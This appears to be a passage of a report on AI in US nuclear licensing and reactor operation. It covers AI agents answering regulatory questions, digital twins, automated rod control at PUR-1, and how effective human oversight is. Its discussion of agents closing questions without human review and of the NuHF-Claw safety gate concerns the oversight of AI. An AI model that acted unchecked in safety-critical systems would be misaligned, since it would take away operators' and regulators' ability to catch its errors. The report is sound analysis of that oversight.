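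Dave and colleagues estimated the automation rates themselves. For complex questions, which provide 80% of the projected saving, their middle scenario assumes that AI replaces 72% of the human work. The researchers support such rates with studies of other jobs, including one in which consultants with AI worked 25% faster and another in which programmers finished a coding task in about 56% less time. None of these studies involved nuclear safety analysis, where someone must be able to defend the result at a hearing. Even the researchers' most cautious scenario for the protocol assumes a 50% saving overall, roughly twice what the consultants achieved.

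The comparison between the two ways of using agents also depends on these rates. Dave and colleagues call the $36 million cost gap between them structural, because only the protocol can automate passing questions between organisations. But they also assume that agents are much less useful without it, replacing only 40% of the internal work on complex questions instead of 72%. They argue that isolated agents can take on fewer tasks because they don't receive structured data from the other side. This is plausible, but they haven't measured it. If both kinds of agent had the protocol's automation rates, the cost without the protocol would be about $43 million instead of $64 million, so more than half of the gap comes from the choice of rates.

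### What experts learn from routine questions

A clarifying question is useful for more than its answer. When an NRC engineer asks how often a monitoring system gives false alarms, the reply also shows how well the applicant understands the system, and an odd number can lead to a more serious question. While preparing the reply, the applicant's engineer may find that the test report doesn't support the figure in the application. This extends Guerra and Khlaaf's argument about writing safety documents to the discussion of those documents. If two AI agents exchange the number in under a minute, nobody in either organisation may think about it.

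The protocol's signature requirement doesn't solve this, because it applies only when the regulator's agent escalates. A person would see an unnecessary RAI before it went out, but no person has to look if the agent accepts a poor answer and closes the question, which is the more dangerous mistake. Staff could in theory notice it in the live record, but they would be watching thousands of messages, nearly all of them unremarkable. The agents might also miss the same problems if both sides use the same language model.

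An agent's routine answer goes into the docket without anyone signing it, and NRC staff might later rely on it in a safety finding. The applicant would be responsible for an answer its own engineers might not know about.

NRC staff could check a random sample of closed exchanges. If they read 59 and found no mistakes, they would have 95% confidence that at most 5% of closed exchanges contain a mistake, by the same calculation as the 59-run bound for simulations. But agents might close about 1,440 routine and standard questions in a review of NuScale's size, and 5% of those would be 72 exchanges with mistakes.

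Experts could also read every answer before the NRC closes a question. By the researchers' figures, routine and standard questions account for only about 4% of the hours that the protocol would save in the middle scenario, so the NRC and the applicant could leave all the work on them to people and still keep about 96% of the projected saving. Reading every answer needn't delay the review, because the time model already includes human review of these questions and they would be finished months before the novel ones.

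## Using digital twins and AI in plant operation

Engineers who find an AI system's mistake in a licence application can usually correct it before it affects a reactor, but in an operating plant they may have only minutes or seconds. Most of the AI in US plants avoids this problem because it only searches and summarises documents. At one small research reactor, however, researchers have used software to adjust the power without anyone on site moving a control rod.

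### The working cycle of a digital twin

A digital twin repeats the same cycle for as long as the plant runs. It reads the sensors, estimates the plant's state, compares its prediction with the measurements, diagnoses any difference and forecasts what will happen next. It then advises an operator or sends a command.

The twin has to estimate the plant's state because sensors cover only part of the plant and every reading contains some error. For example, a plant might have a thermometer where water leaves the core but none inside the fuel, so the twin calculates the fuel temperature.

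*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital twin of Purdue University's research reactor. The twin has to finish each cycle within a second to keep up with the reactor's controller. On computing clusters, detailed simulations typically took 2 hours for the neutrons and 8.6 hours for the cooling water, so the team trained surrogate models for the neutron calculations. The cooling water changes temperature slowly, so its simulation can update less often.

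The twin combines predictions and measurements with a Kalman filter, a standard method from the 1960s. For a single quantity that a sensor measures directly, the update is:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how far the estimate moves towards the measurement. It equals P/(P + R), where P is the square of the prediction's typical error and R is the square of the sensor's. A very noisy sensor gives a K close to 0, so its measurements barely change the twin's estimate.

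Suppose water enters a core at 270°C and the twin predicts that it will leave at 300°C, but the outlet thermometer reads 304°C. If the prediction and the thermometer each have a typical error of 1 degree, K is 0.5 and the new estimate is 302°C.

The twin also tests whether a 4-degree difference could be due to chance. It squares the difference and divides by P + R, which gives 16/2 = 8. Theos and colleagues give a basic threshold of 3.84, which ordinary noise exceeds 5% of the time, so a result of 8 would raise an alarm.

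The alarm and the outlet reading alone aren't enough to identify the cause. Either the thermometer has drifted, so the water is still at 300°C and the estimate is 2 degrees too high, or the water really is at 304°C and the estimate is 2 degrees too low.

A flow meter can help show whether a rise in the reactor's outlet temperature is real or the thermometer has drifted. In a reactor where the water normally warms by 30 degrees in the core, the flow must fall by about 12% for the water to warm by 34 degrees at the same power. If the flow meter shows that drop, the rise is real and a pump may be failing. If flow, power and inlet temperature haven't changed, the thermometer has probably drifted. A second thermometer of the same make would be weaker evidence, because both could drift for the same reason.

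Slow drift is harder to detect. Suppose the twin starts each prediction from its last estimate, and the thermometer drifts by 0.1 degrees per update. With K at 0.5, the difference between prediction and measurement settles at 0.2 degrees. This gives a test result of 0.02, which is too low to trigger the alarm, so the estimate follows the faulty thermometer indefinitely. If the twin also calculates the temperature from power and flow, comparing that value with the measurement can reveal the drift.

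False alarms are a problem too. At one test a second, a 5% false alarm rate would produce about 4,300 false alarms a day. Theos and colleagues suggest tracking how often alarms occur over a period, which filters out isolated ones but takes longer to reveal a real fault.

### Six uses, from documents to shutdown

The harm from a wrong output depends on how directly it affects the reactor.

| Use | Possible result of a wrong output |
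|---|---|
| Document assistant | An engineer relies on the wrong record |
| Maintenance prediction | Technicians leave a failing part in service |
| Fault diagnosis | Staff look for the wrong problem |
| Advice to operators | An operator takes the wrong action |
| Automatic control | The reactor's power changes before anyone checks |
| Protection system | The reactor doesn't shut down when it should |

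Document assistants are the only AI tools that commercial plants have widely adopted. IEEE Spectrum reported in October 2026 that plant operators had been offered AI for nearly all 94 US reactors that year and had accepted it for most of them, according to extracts in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The article described this as integrating AI into the fleet's operations, which suggests a larger role than the tools have. It also reported that the language models from the two main suppliers, Atomic Canyon and Nuclearn, give their output to people and play no part in running the plant.

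According to World Nuclear News, one part of Atomic Canyon's Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) uses NRC guidance and industry standards to answer questions, and another covers operating experience. If a valve keeps sticking, for example, an engineer could look for similar problems at other plants. The answers cite the original records, which the engineer can check.

Three industry organisations chose Atomic Canyon through a competition and helped develop and validate NIVA, according to Axios. Nuclearn reports more than 65 US partners, including operating plants and the reactor developer NuScale. The tools have spread quickly, but these figures don't measure how many engineers use them or how often the answers are right.

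An open benchmark for language models in nuclear work would help. Atomic Canyon announced plans in September 2025 to create one within six months, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks*. Most of the claimed time savings are also still goals. At Diablo Canyon, for example, the aim was to cut document searches from hours to seconds, according to Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power*.

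Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, doesn't expect AI to make decisions about running plants in either the short or long term, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026). The plans for Prometheus are much more ambitious and would have AI agents manage routine plant tasks.

### Predicting wear and diagnosing faults

To predict when equipment will need maintenance, a model learns what is normal for it, such as how much a pump vibrates at each speed, and then estimates when a gradual change will reach a limit. Important parts seldom fail in nuclear plants, so there are few real failures to learn from. Written records can help a little. Theos and colleagues report that the plant owner Exelon trained a language model on old incident reports to identify the ways equipment fails.

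Forecasting has reached commercial plants in at least one related area. Blue Wave AI Labs worked with Constellation and Southern Nuclear on ThermalLimits.ai, which forecasts how close the fuel in a boiling water reactor will come to its thermal limits. The International Atomic Energy Agency gave the project an innovation award in 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission*. The involvement of two large operators suggests that the forecasts are useful, but the award does not show how accurate they are, as a published error rate would.

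Researchers at Purdue's reactor used an algorithm to predict changes in a measure of how steadily the reactor produces power. They reported 99% accuracy, according to Modern Power Systems' *The first nuke experiments of their kind in the USA*. That figure is hard to interpret without comparing it with a simple forecast, because predicting no change can also be very accurate when a reactor is running steadily.

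Argonne's PRO-AID diagnoses faults by combining automated reasoning with a language model that explains to staff what seems to be wrong, according to Human Progress' *Nuclear power is back and now AI can help manage the reactors*. This design is sensible if the automated reasoning identifies the fault and the language model only describes it. The explanation could still be fluent and wrong, so staff need to see the readings behind it. The error rates in Argonne's mock licence application for PRO-AID came from simulated runs, which are weaker evidence than a record of faults found in a working plant.

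Theos and colleagues explain alarms differently, using a tool in their twin that calculates how much each signal contributed. In the earlier example, it might show that the outlet thermometer accounted for nearly all of the alarm and the flow meter for none. An operator would then know to check the thermometer, although the result wouldn't prove that it was at fault.

### Advice before an operator acts

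The Purdue twin can also forecast the effect of moving a control rod before the operator moves it. The team tested the twin's power predictions while operators twice raised the reactor from zero to 10% power, then to 65%, and brought it back to zero. The predictions differed from the measured power by 9.2% on average, just inside the team's 10% target.

With an error of that size, the twin could warn an operator who was about to raise the power far too much, but it couldn't reliably distinguish between two rod movements whose results differ by 2%. Theos and colleagues attribute most of the error to poor calibration of the curves that relate rod position to its effect on the chain reaction, and to errors that build up from one model to the next.

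The twin's map of neutrons in the core has a similar problem. The surrogate that draws it differed from the detailed simulation by 3.6% on average, although the error reached 70% in a few places, mainly where there were few neutrons. The surrogate was off by 17.8% on average when compared with measurements from gold foils placed around the core, while the detailed simulation was off by 6.8%. An operator who knew only the 3.6% figure would trust the map too much.

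The temperature forecast takes about 100 seconds to calculate. If the operator moves a rod before it finishes, the twin has to start again. This is acceptable at Purdue because the water heats up slowly (by about 0.2 degrees an hour in one experiment), but a power reactor can change a lot in 100 seconds. Advice also gives operators one more thing to watch and judge.

### Automatic control of PUR-1

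In July 2026, INL, Purdue and the University of Illinois announced that they had remotely and automatically adjusted the power of Purdue's PUR-1 reactor in real time. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) described the test in September as the first such experiment in the US.

The system linked computers in Idaho, the reactor in Indiana and Microsoft's Azure cloud in Virginia. It calculated how far to move an auxiliary rod and sent the instructions to Indiana. It kept the power steady by correcting small fluctuations, without anyone at the reactor moving a rod by hand.

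The initial version used a conventional digital control loop to adjust the power automatically, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026). Such a loop usually measures the power, compares it with a target and moves the rod to reduce the difference, much as cruise control adjusts a car's speed. Engineers have used loops like this for decades.

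The team then made the loop more autonomous with reinforcement learning, a type of AI that learns by trial and error which actions score well. The learned model ran inside software that simulates the reactor's physics. The remote and automatic adjustment had already worked without AI. The announcement doesn't give the size of the power changes or compare the AI with the conventional loop, so there is no evidence yet that the AI controlled the reactor better.

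The reactor's own safety systems could override the software throughout the test. The auxiliary rod, a container of indium foils on a motorised arm, was built for experiments. It is separate from the three control rods and has only a small effect on the reactor. This was a careful way to run the test, but it meant the software never had to start up the reactor, follow large changes in demand or deal with a fault.

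Microsoft's *Powering America's Genesis Mission* (2026), published nine days later, made a broader claim, crediting INL with showing that the cloud can enable autonomous remote operation of "nuclear power generators". This appears to refer to the same experiment, since Azure was one of the three sites. But PUR-1 doesn't generate electricity, and it is small enough for its pool of water to cool it without pumps.

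Remote control also depends on the connection. When measurements stop arriving, the Purdue twin keeps predicting the reactor's state, and a controller can use those predictions in place of the missing readings. This is reasonable for a second or two. If the gap lasts longer, the controller is relying on a simulation and would not detect a real change in the reactor. A remote controller therefore needs a time limit, after which it leaves the rod where it is and people on site take over.

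### A language model that moves control rods in simulation

Researchers have studied neural networks for reactor control since at least the 1990s. These controllers usually work for only one plant, so Lee, Roy and colleagues tried to build a model they could adapt to different reactors (*Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, 2025). They tested it only in simulation.

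A small language model with 360 million parameters was trained on simulated examples of control rod movements. The model receives a desired power level and outputs the rod movements as numbers. A physics simulator then simulates these movements, and the run succeeds if the final power is close enough to the target.

The model got within 1% of the target in 6% of runs when trained on 1,000 examples and in 92% when trained on 100,000. With the larger training set, no test run missed by more than 10%. The model also came to move a single group of rods about 95% of the time, although the training examples were balanced among four types of movement. After some further training, it succeeded in more than 94% of runs on a second, simpler simulator.

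The improvement is impressive, but reactor control needs much stronger evidence. Lee and colleagues used 2,000 test runs for each version. If none of the 2,000 missed by more than 10%, the reasoning behind the 59-run bound gives 95% confidence that such misses occur in at most about 0.15% of cases. At that upper limit, a plant that changed power ten times a day could still have about five such misses a year.

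The bound also applies only to normal conditions like those in the tests. Lee and colleagues state that their work doesn't yet cover abnormal operation, faulty sensors or the uncertainty of the model's choices. Each test was a single manoeuvre, so the model didn't have to recover from its own earlier mistakes. Lee and colleagues present the model as a possible component of a larger system with independent checks, and the evidence supports little more than that.

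Control decisions also affect how quickly equipment wears out. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) combines reinforcement learning with estimates of equipment health for a reactor concept cooled by molten salt. Such a controller might change power more gradually to reduce strain on a worn pump, but it would protect the wrong part if the health estimate were wrong.

### Why protection systems are different

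A protection system shuts the reactor down when a measurement crosses a limit. It usually has several separate channels, so that one failure can't disable it, and very simple logic, so that engineers can test it thoroughly. None of the projects above gave AI this job. In January 2025, a researcher named Zhao predicted that the industry would not let AI "take control" of reactors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025).

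AI could still weaken protection indirectly. Suppose an AI controller and the shutdown system both rely on the outlet thermometer from the earlier example, which has drifted and now reads 10 degrees too low. The controller raises the power to correct a fall in temperature that hasn't happened, and the shutdown system doesn't react because it receives the same false reading. This is a common-cause failure, and a better AI model wouldn't prevent it. The shutdown system needs its own sensors, and it shouldn't use a twin's estimate in place of a missing measurement.

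### Why a twin goes out of date

A digital twin that matches a plant on its first day will gradually become less accurate. As fuel burns, the uranium runs down and substances that absorb neutrons build up, so the same control rod movement has a different effect a year later. Deposits form in heat exchangers, pumps wear, sensors drift, and replacement parts behave slightly differently from the old ones.

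Theos and colleagues concluded that even after testing a twin before use, engineers need to recheck its models against new data and sometimes retrain them. This need would be greater in a commercial plant, because PUR-1 runs at such low power that its fuel barely changes.

Updating a twin has its own risks, so engineers need to repeat a surrogate's tests after retraining it. Nearly all the new data will come from normal operation, so the update could improve the twin's predictions for ordinary days and worsen them for accidents. The twin can also learn to treat a fault as normal. If a heat exchanger slowly clogs and engineers retrain the twin every month, each version will treat the latest condition as healthy and none will raise an alarm.

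Lim, Lee and Bang (2026), in *Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal—Hydraulic Surrogate Models*, tested a way to control such updates on an electrically heated experimental loop that imitates a pressurised water reactor. The surrogate uses the last 60 seconds of measurements to predict 77 quantities, such as temperatures, pressures and flows, over the next 10 seconds.

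The team trained it on just over two hours of data, then ran it in two unfamiliar situations. In one, they had added a device that removes heat without a pump. In the other, the equipment was the same but power and flow followed a new schedule.

When the surrogate started making large errors, the system trained possible replacements in the background. A replacement could take over only if it passed fixed tests, or "gates". It had to reduce the average error without making the largest errors worse, exceeding the warning level more often or producing more values outside the allowed range. In the most elaborate version, five AI agents monitored the errors, suggested causes and recommended which models to try. They could object to a replacement, but they couldn't override the gates.

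| Method | Average error | Forecasts above the warning level |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 7.06 | 56.8% |
| Scheduled background training | 6.96 | 54.1% |
| Updates under fixed rules | 6.54 | 46.4% |
| Background training with five agents | 5.72 | 35.8% |

The agents' version had 19% less error than the surrogate without updates. The average combines temperatures, pressures and flows, so 5.72 has no single unit. Lim and colleagues set the warning level at 5, so even the best method's average error was above it. With only six runs per method, they could show that the agents' version did better than the surrogate without updates, but not that it did better than the fixed rules.

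In those six runs, each covering less than an hour of operation, the agents' version replaced the surrogate 13 times, or about twice per run. The replacements were different types of neural network, so testing the original would have provided little evidence about the model in use by the end of a run. Lim and colleagues checked the final models against the original training data. The average error there fell from 2.91 to 1.96, so the updates had not made the models less accurate overall for normal operation, although errors rose for some individual measurements.

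The gates are much less thorough than the tests that a safety analysis would need. After a small update, for example, the system checks the new version on 16 samples. Even if those samples were independent, 16 passes would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is at most about 17%. The system restores the previous model only if the new one produces impossible or extreme values. The team also designed a trigger for persistent large errors but turned it off for these tests.

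The gates also can't detect a faulty sensor, because they compare each model with the measurements. If the thermometer has drifted, the model that best reproduces the drift will pass. For anything operators rely on, it would be safer to keep a fixed version in service and test its replacement on past faults and simulated accidents as well as recent data. Engineers should also compare every new version with the original, because many small updates can add up to a large change without anyone noticing.

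### Connecting AI to plant networks

Unlike a document assistant, which can run without any link to a reactor's controls, a digital twin needs live data from the plant. An attacker might use the connection that supplies this data.

The usual protection is a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. A common design has a light source on the plant's side and a light detector on the twin's, with no hardware to send anything back. An attacker who takes over the twin can't reach the plant through that link. Firewalls, by contrast, rely on software that may contain errors.

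A diode also rules out automatic control, because it blocks commands from the twin to the plant. Theos and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a twin has to exchange data in both directions and a one-way version is only a "digital shadow". Operators of commercial plants can get forecasts, diagnoses and advice from a digital shadow while keeping the diode.

At PUR-1, data leaves the reactor's control system through a one-way data diode. The twin's commands go to the auxiliary rod, which has a separate controller, not to the reactor's main controls. An attacker who took over the twin could still move the auxiliary rod. The main protection is that the rod can change the power only slightly, whatever its position. A commercial plant that let AI move its real control rods would lose that protection.

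Encryption helps protect data sent between sites, but it takes time. Theos and colleagues measured an average delay of 390 milliseconds when they sent up to 2,000 encrypted signals, which left 610 milliseconds of the one-second cycle for everything else. The power calculations still finished in time, but the three-dimensional neutron map was sometimes late, mainly because drawing it took time, so the team suggests updating the display less often.

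Neither encryption nor a diode checks whether the data is true. If an attacker changes a sensor reading inside the plant, the diode will pass on the false reading and the twin will base its advice on it. An operator who follows that advice brings the twin's output back into the plant, which the diode was supposed to prevent. If the model runs inside the plant, software updates give attackers another way in, because someone has to carry the retrained model inside.

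Purdue researchers have tested whether machine learning can tell cyberattacks from ordinary faults, according to Purdue University's *At Indiana’s only nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments*. The NRC published the report from one of these projects. Attacks and faults can look alike in the reactor data, so Purdue's digital twin also monitors network activity. For example, a sudden 4-degree rise in a thermometer reading is more suspicious if an unknown computer joined the network a minute earlier.

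Stylianos Chatzidakis, who leads the Purdue work, has suggested that staff in one distant control room could monitor several reactors at once, which would reduce operating costs. This would also make security more important. If the reactors shared the same digital twin software and network, one successful attack or bad update could affect all of them at the same time.

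## Making human oversight effective

Nicholas Buggs, an IT official at the NRC, said in March 2026 that the agency's experts are "always validating, always looking at the outputs" of AI tools, FedScoop reports. Nearly every plan for AI in nuclear power includes a similar promise, but it can mean very little, because a human is still in the loop when an engineer skims a 200-page chapter and signs it, or when an operator accepts a recommendation without having time to look at the evidence.

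### Five conditions an auditor could check

A named person has to be responsible for checking each important output, and has to know the subject well enough to have done the work without the tool. A review attributed only to "the engineering team" does not meet this requirement, and neither does a signature from a software specialist who has never analysed a loss-of-coolant accident.

That person also needs the authority to reject work. The authority may be in the job description, but rejecting a chapter is hard when the company has promised to file it on Friday. An auditor could look for past rejections and find out what happened to the schedule and to the people who made them.

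Multiplying the number of items by the minutes each takes to check is an easy way to estimate in advance whether there will be enough time.

The reviewer needs evidence that doesn't come from the AI, such as the original test report, a raw sensor reading or a separate calculation. If a model has confused a safety limit with an operating range, as Gordian sometimes did, its summary will probably repeat the mistake.

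Finally, a record should show what the reviewer opened, recalculated and changed. The signatures in the Regulatory Context Protocol would show who approved a statement, but not whether that person had read the source.

| Condition | Design engineer | Licensing reviewer | Control-room operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification | Has done this kind of analysis without AI | Expert in the subject, independent of the applicant | Licensed or otherwise qualified for that plant |
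| Authority to refuse | Can hold back the design | Can ask again or withhold a finding | Can reject advice and shut the reactor down |
| Time | Hours or days | Days or weeks | Seconds or minutes |
| Other evidence | Source documents, hand calculations, a second code | The applicant's calculations, the NRC's own runs | Instruments whose readings don't pass through the AI |
| Record | Values traced and tests run | Reasons for accepting each answer | Automatic log of advice, readings and actions |

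A licensing reviewer can take longer over a doubtful answer, though others may be waiting, but an operator usually can't. Most checks on an operator's AI adviser therefore have to happen before it is used in the control room.

Federal quality assurance rules require someone other than the original designer to check a safety-related design. An engineer who instructs an AI agent and then reviews its output is arguably the designer, so someone else should do the formal check.

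### Approval before action, or supervision during it

An action that needs a person's approval waits while that person is busy or unsure. But a person who only supervises has to notice a mistake, understand it and intervene before it does harm.

Suppose a faulty controller would bring a reactor to its automatic shutdown point in four minutes. An operator who takes two minutes to notice the fault, two more to find its cause and half a minute to act is too late, however well qualified. The designers could slow the controller down, add an earlier alarm or require approval for large changes, any of which would probably achieve more than telling the operator to pay closer attention.

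Requiring human approval doesn't always make a reactor safer, because some protective actions can't wait. An automatic shutdown should never need approval. A reasonable starting point is to let simple, well-tested automation reduce power by itself, but require approval before AI raises power or disables a protection. Engineers would still have to look for exceptions, since an unnecessary shutdown puts some strain on a plant.

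### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias leads people to make errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the tool didn't flag. A reviewer would make an error of commission by accepting a false leakage limit in a draft, and an error of omission by failing to notice that the draft never mentions the reactor protection system.

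Much of the experimental evidence comes from medicine. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. These figures don't show how well the radiologists would have done without suggestions.

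Language models can mislead experts too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training and could choose to consult ChatGPT on six invented cases. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Despite their training and freedom to ignore the tool, the physicians whose ChatGPT answers contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free answers.

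Other studies found much smaller effects. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public on an aircraft identification task. Neither group switched to wrong AI advice more than 9% of the time. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in. Among studies of experts doing their real jobs, three found much weaker evidence of bias and four found none.

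That is somewhat reassuring for nuclear work, where the reviewers are experts and the stakes are obvious. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a similarly reassuring result from a trial in real clinics, where physicians' notes showed no detectable sign of copying from a chatbot's assessments. But the researchers didn't plant errors, so the trial can't show what the physicians would have done with a bad assessment.

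The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer AI mistakes when a correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. A drafting tool that accepts a paragraph with one click but requires a form to reject it would probably discourage corrections in the same way.

Explanations from the AI don't reliably help reviewers. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they can increase reliance on wrong answers, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. In a licence application, linking a number to the right row of a test report makes it easier to check, while a fluent paragraph about why the number is correct gives the reviewer more to check.

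### Reviewing 1,000 statements

Suppose an AI tool drafts a chapter containing 1,000 statements that a reviewer can check against a source, and 20 of them are wrong. A careful reviewer who catches 85% of the errors would leave 3 in the chapter, while one who trusts the tool and catches 50% would leave 10. These numbers are illustrative.

Checking 1,000 statements at five minutes each takes about 83 hours, or two working weeks. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) notes that researchers disagree on whether time pressure makes automation bias worse. Even if it doesn't, a short deadline lets errors through because the reviewer can't check every statement. In a 40-hour week, the careful reviewer could check only 480 statements, which would contain nine or ten of the errors, and would catch about eight. That would leave 12 in the chapter, more than the trusting reviewer left.

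A better tool may not produce a much better chapter if the reviewer becomes less careful. With careful checking, the old version left 3 errors. If a new version makes only 5 errors but the reviewer relaxes and catches half of them, an average of 2.5 remain.

A second reviewer may miss the same errors as the first. If the second also catches half of all errors, and has an even chance of catching each one the first missed, the trusting reviewer's 10 missed errors would fall to 5. But suppose 10 of the 20 errors are numbers that don't match the cited page, and the other 10 are accurate quotations from documents about a different reactor. If both reviewers only compare each statement with its cited page, both will find the first 10 and miss the rest, so the second review will add 83 hours of work without catching any more errors.

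The second person would help more by doing a different job, such as listing what the chapter should contain before reading it, or recalculating the most important results from the original data. A second AI model would be cheaper than a second person, but *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* warns that errors can be correlated when one AI system evaluates another.

### Does automation make operators safer?

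In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), human-factors psychologists at the NRC, write that operators in many advanced reactors will mostly supervise automated systems and do little by hand. They expect long periods with little to do, then sudden heavy demands when something goes wrong. By then an operator may have lost situation awareness, an accurate understanding of what the plant is doing and what it will do next.

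More automation improves performance when it works, but people cope worse when it fails. Some researchers call this trade-off the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. A meta-analysis of 18 studies supported the idea, although few of those studies involved real operators in complex workplaces.

By contrast, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reported that crews' situation awareness rose with automation and that they handled failures no worse. The licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. A computerised procedure system gave them varying amounts of help, from none to a high degree of automation.

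Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who conducted the meta-analysis, disputed this in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). They pointed out that the failure in the experiment was a valve that didn't close, while the procedure system kept working. The measure of awareness tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not what the readings were. Each condition had only eight crews, possibly too few to detect a difference, and the operators' own ratings suggested that they felt less involved as automation increased.

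The objection about the valve seems decisive when applied to AI advisers. The experiment is good evidence that a working assistant needn't harm a trained crew's response to a plant fault, but not about how a crew responds when its assistant recommends the wrong step.

Supporters of automation argue more broadly that people make many mistakes of their own. *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which digital control rooms reduced human error from 49% to 41%. If these are shares of all incidents, the drop doesn't necessarily mean that people made fewer mistakes. The share would also fall to 41% if human error caused 49 of 100 incidents before the change and 49 of 120 after it.

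The meta-analysis provides stronger support, as it found that automation improved routine performance and reduced workload. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI.

Whether an adviser helps overall depends on how often it is right. Suppose an operator diagnoses 90% of faults correctly alone, 98% with correct advice and 50% with wrong advice. If the adviser is right with probability p, it improves the operator's accuracy when:

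0.98p + 0.50(1 − p) > 0.90

This requires p to be above about 83%. An adviser that is right 95% of the time would raise the operator's accuracy to about 96%. But if the adviser is right only 60% of the time in rare accidents, because its training data contained few of them, the operator's accuracy in those accidents would fall to about 79%.

Skill decay could distort the comparison over the years. If operators lose practice and correctly diagnose only 80% of faults on their own, the adviser needs to be right just 63% of the time to look useful. The adviser would then seem more valuable partly because operators had become worse at the job. Morrow and Hughes Green recommend regular training and realistic simulation for critical tasks that operators rarely perform by hand.

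Engineers who review documents may never acquire the skill needed to do it well. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which fluent AI assistance left people feeling they understood a subject well, although they had learned the least. A company that lets AI write all its first drafts may eventually run short of people qualified to check them.

### NuHF-Claw

In April 2026, researchers at Tsinghua University and other Chinese institutions described NuHF-Claw, a system that limits what an AI agent may do based on an estimate of the operator's mental state. It is intended for digital control rooms, where operators can lose time or make mistakes while moving between screens.

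A neural network identifies the event from 33 plant measurements. Another component finds the relevant procedure and links each step to the buttons and displays the operator will need. A simulated operator then works through those steps. It uses ACT-R, a computer model of human attention, memory and movement, to predict how long the real operator will take and where confusion is likely. A language model separately estimates the chance of human error in the circumstances.

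A "safety gate" combines these estimates into one probability. The agent may help with minor screen navigation when the risk is low, but when the risk is high it can only suggest an action, explain the risk and wait for the operator's approval.

Restricting the agent when conditions are difficult is sensible, but the gate then requires an overloaded operator to read and judge a suggestion. The language model's part of the assessment can take 150 seconds, which is too long for some decisions. The system estimates the operator's state mainly by simulation, though Xiao and colleagues plan to add eye tracking and measurements of brain activity.

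They tested the system with graduate students on a full-scope simulator of the HTR-PM600, a Chinese gas-cooled reactor design. The students each followed reactor shutdown procedures for 20 to 40 minutes, with a reward for speed to put them under pressure. The paper gives the number of students as three in one place and six in another, but the roughly three hours of data it reports fit six better.

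Xiao and colleagues report that the predicted times closely agreed with records of the students' mouse movements, and the predicted workload with questionnaires. But they didn't test whether the agent's advice helped anyone, or report how many unsafe recommendations the gate blocked. *Eye-Tracking Evidence for TACOM-Based Assessment of Procedural Task Complexity*, a simulator study with 21 graduate students, warns that such participants don't represent licensed crews, which applies here too. Trials of NuHF-Claw with working crews are still a future goal.

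The students also used a paper card on which they circled each action before taking it and crossed it off afterwards. The researchers credit the card with eliminating skipped steps. They had no comparison group without it, but a utility could try the card immediately at almost no cost.

### US rules on operators and staffing

The most detailed US rules on human oversight concern the control room. In 1983, after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC set minimum numbers of licensed operators and senior operators for every shift (10 CFR 50.54(m)). It was responding to concerns about whether plants had enough qualified people to handle an emergency.

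The NRC finalised Part 53, a more flexible alternative for advanced reactors, in March 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). Applicants propose their own staffing plan, which the NRC must approve. eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires the plan to explain how operators can get help from someone with engineering expertise in situations their training and procedures don't cover.

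Part 53 divides plants into two classes. An interaction-dependent plant needs operators to help control some accidents, so human-factors analysis must support its staffing numbers. A self-reliant plant can meet the safety criteria without human action. It can use "generally licensed" operators, who don't need the individual licences that older rules require (Perkins Coie, *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework*). Operators at both kinds of plant must be able to shut the reactor down immediately from wherever they work.

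Under eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, only qualified operators may manipulate the controls, but automation may already make some decisions. A plant may adjust its power to follow grid demand if an operator, an automated control system or a suitably cautious protection system can immediately refuse an unsafe request, so the authority to refuse doesn't have to belong to a person.

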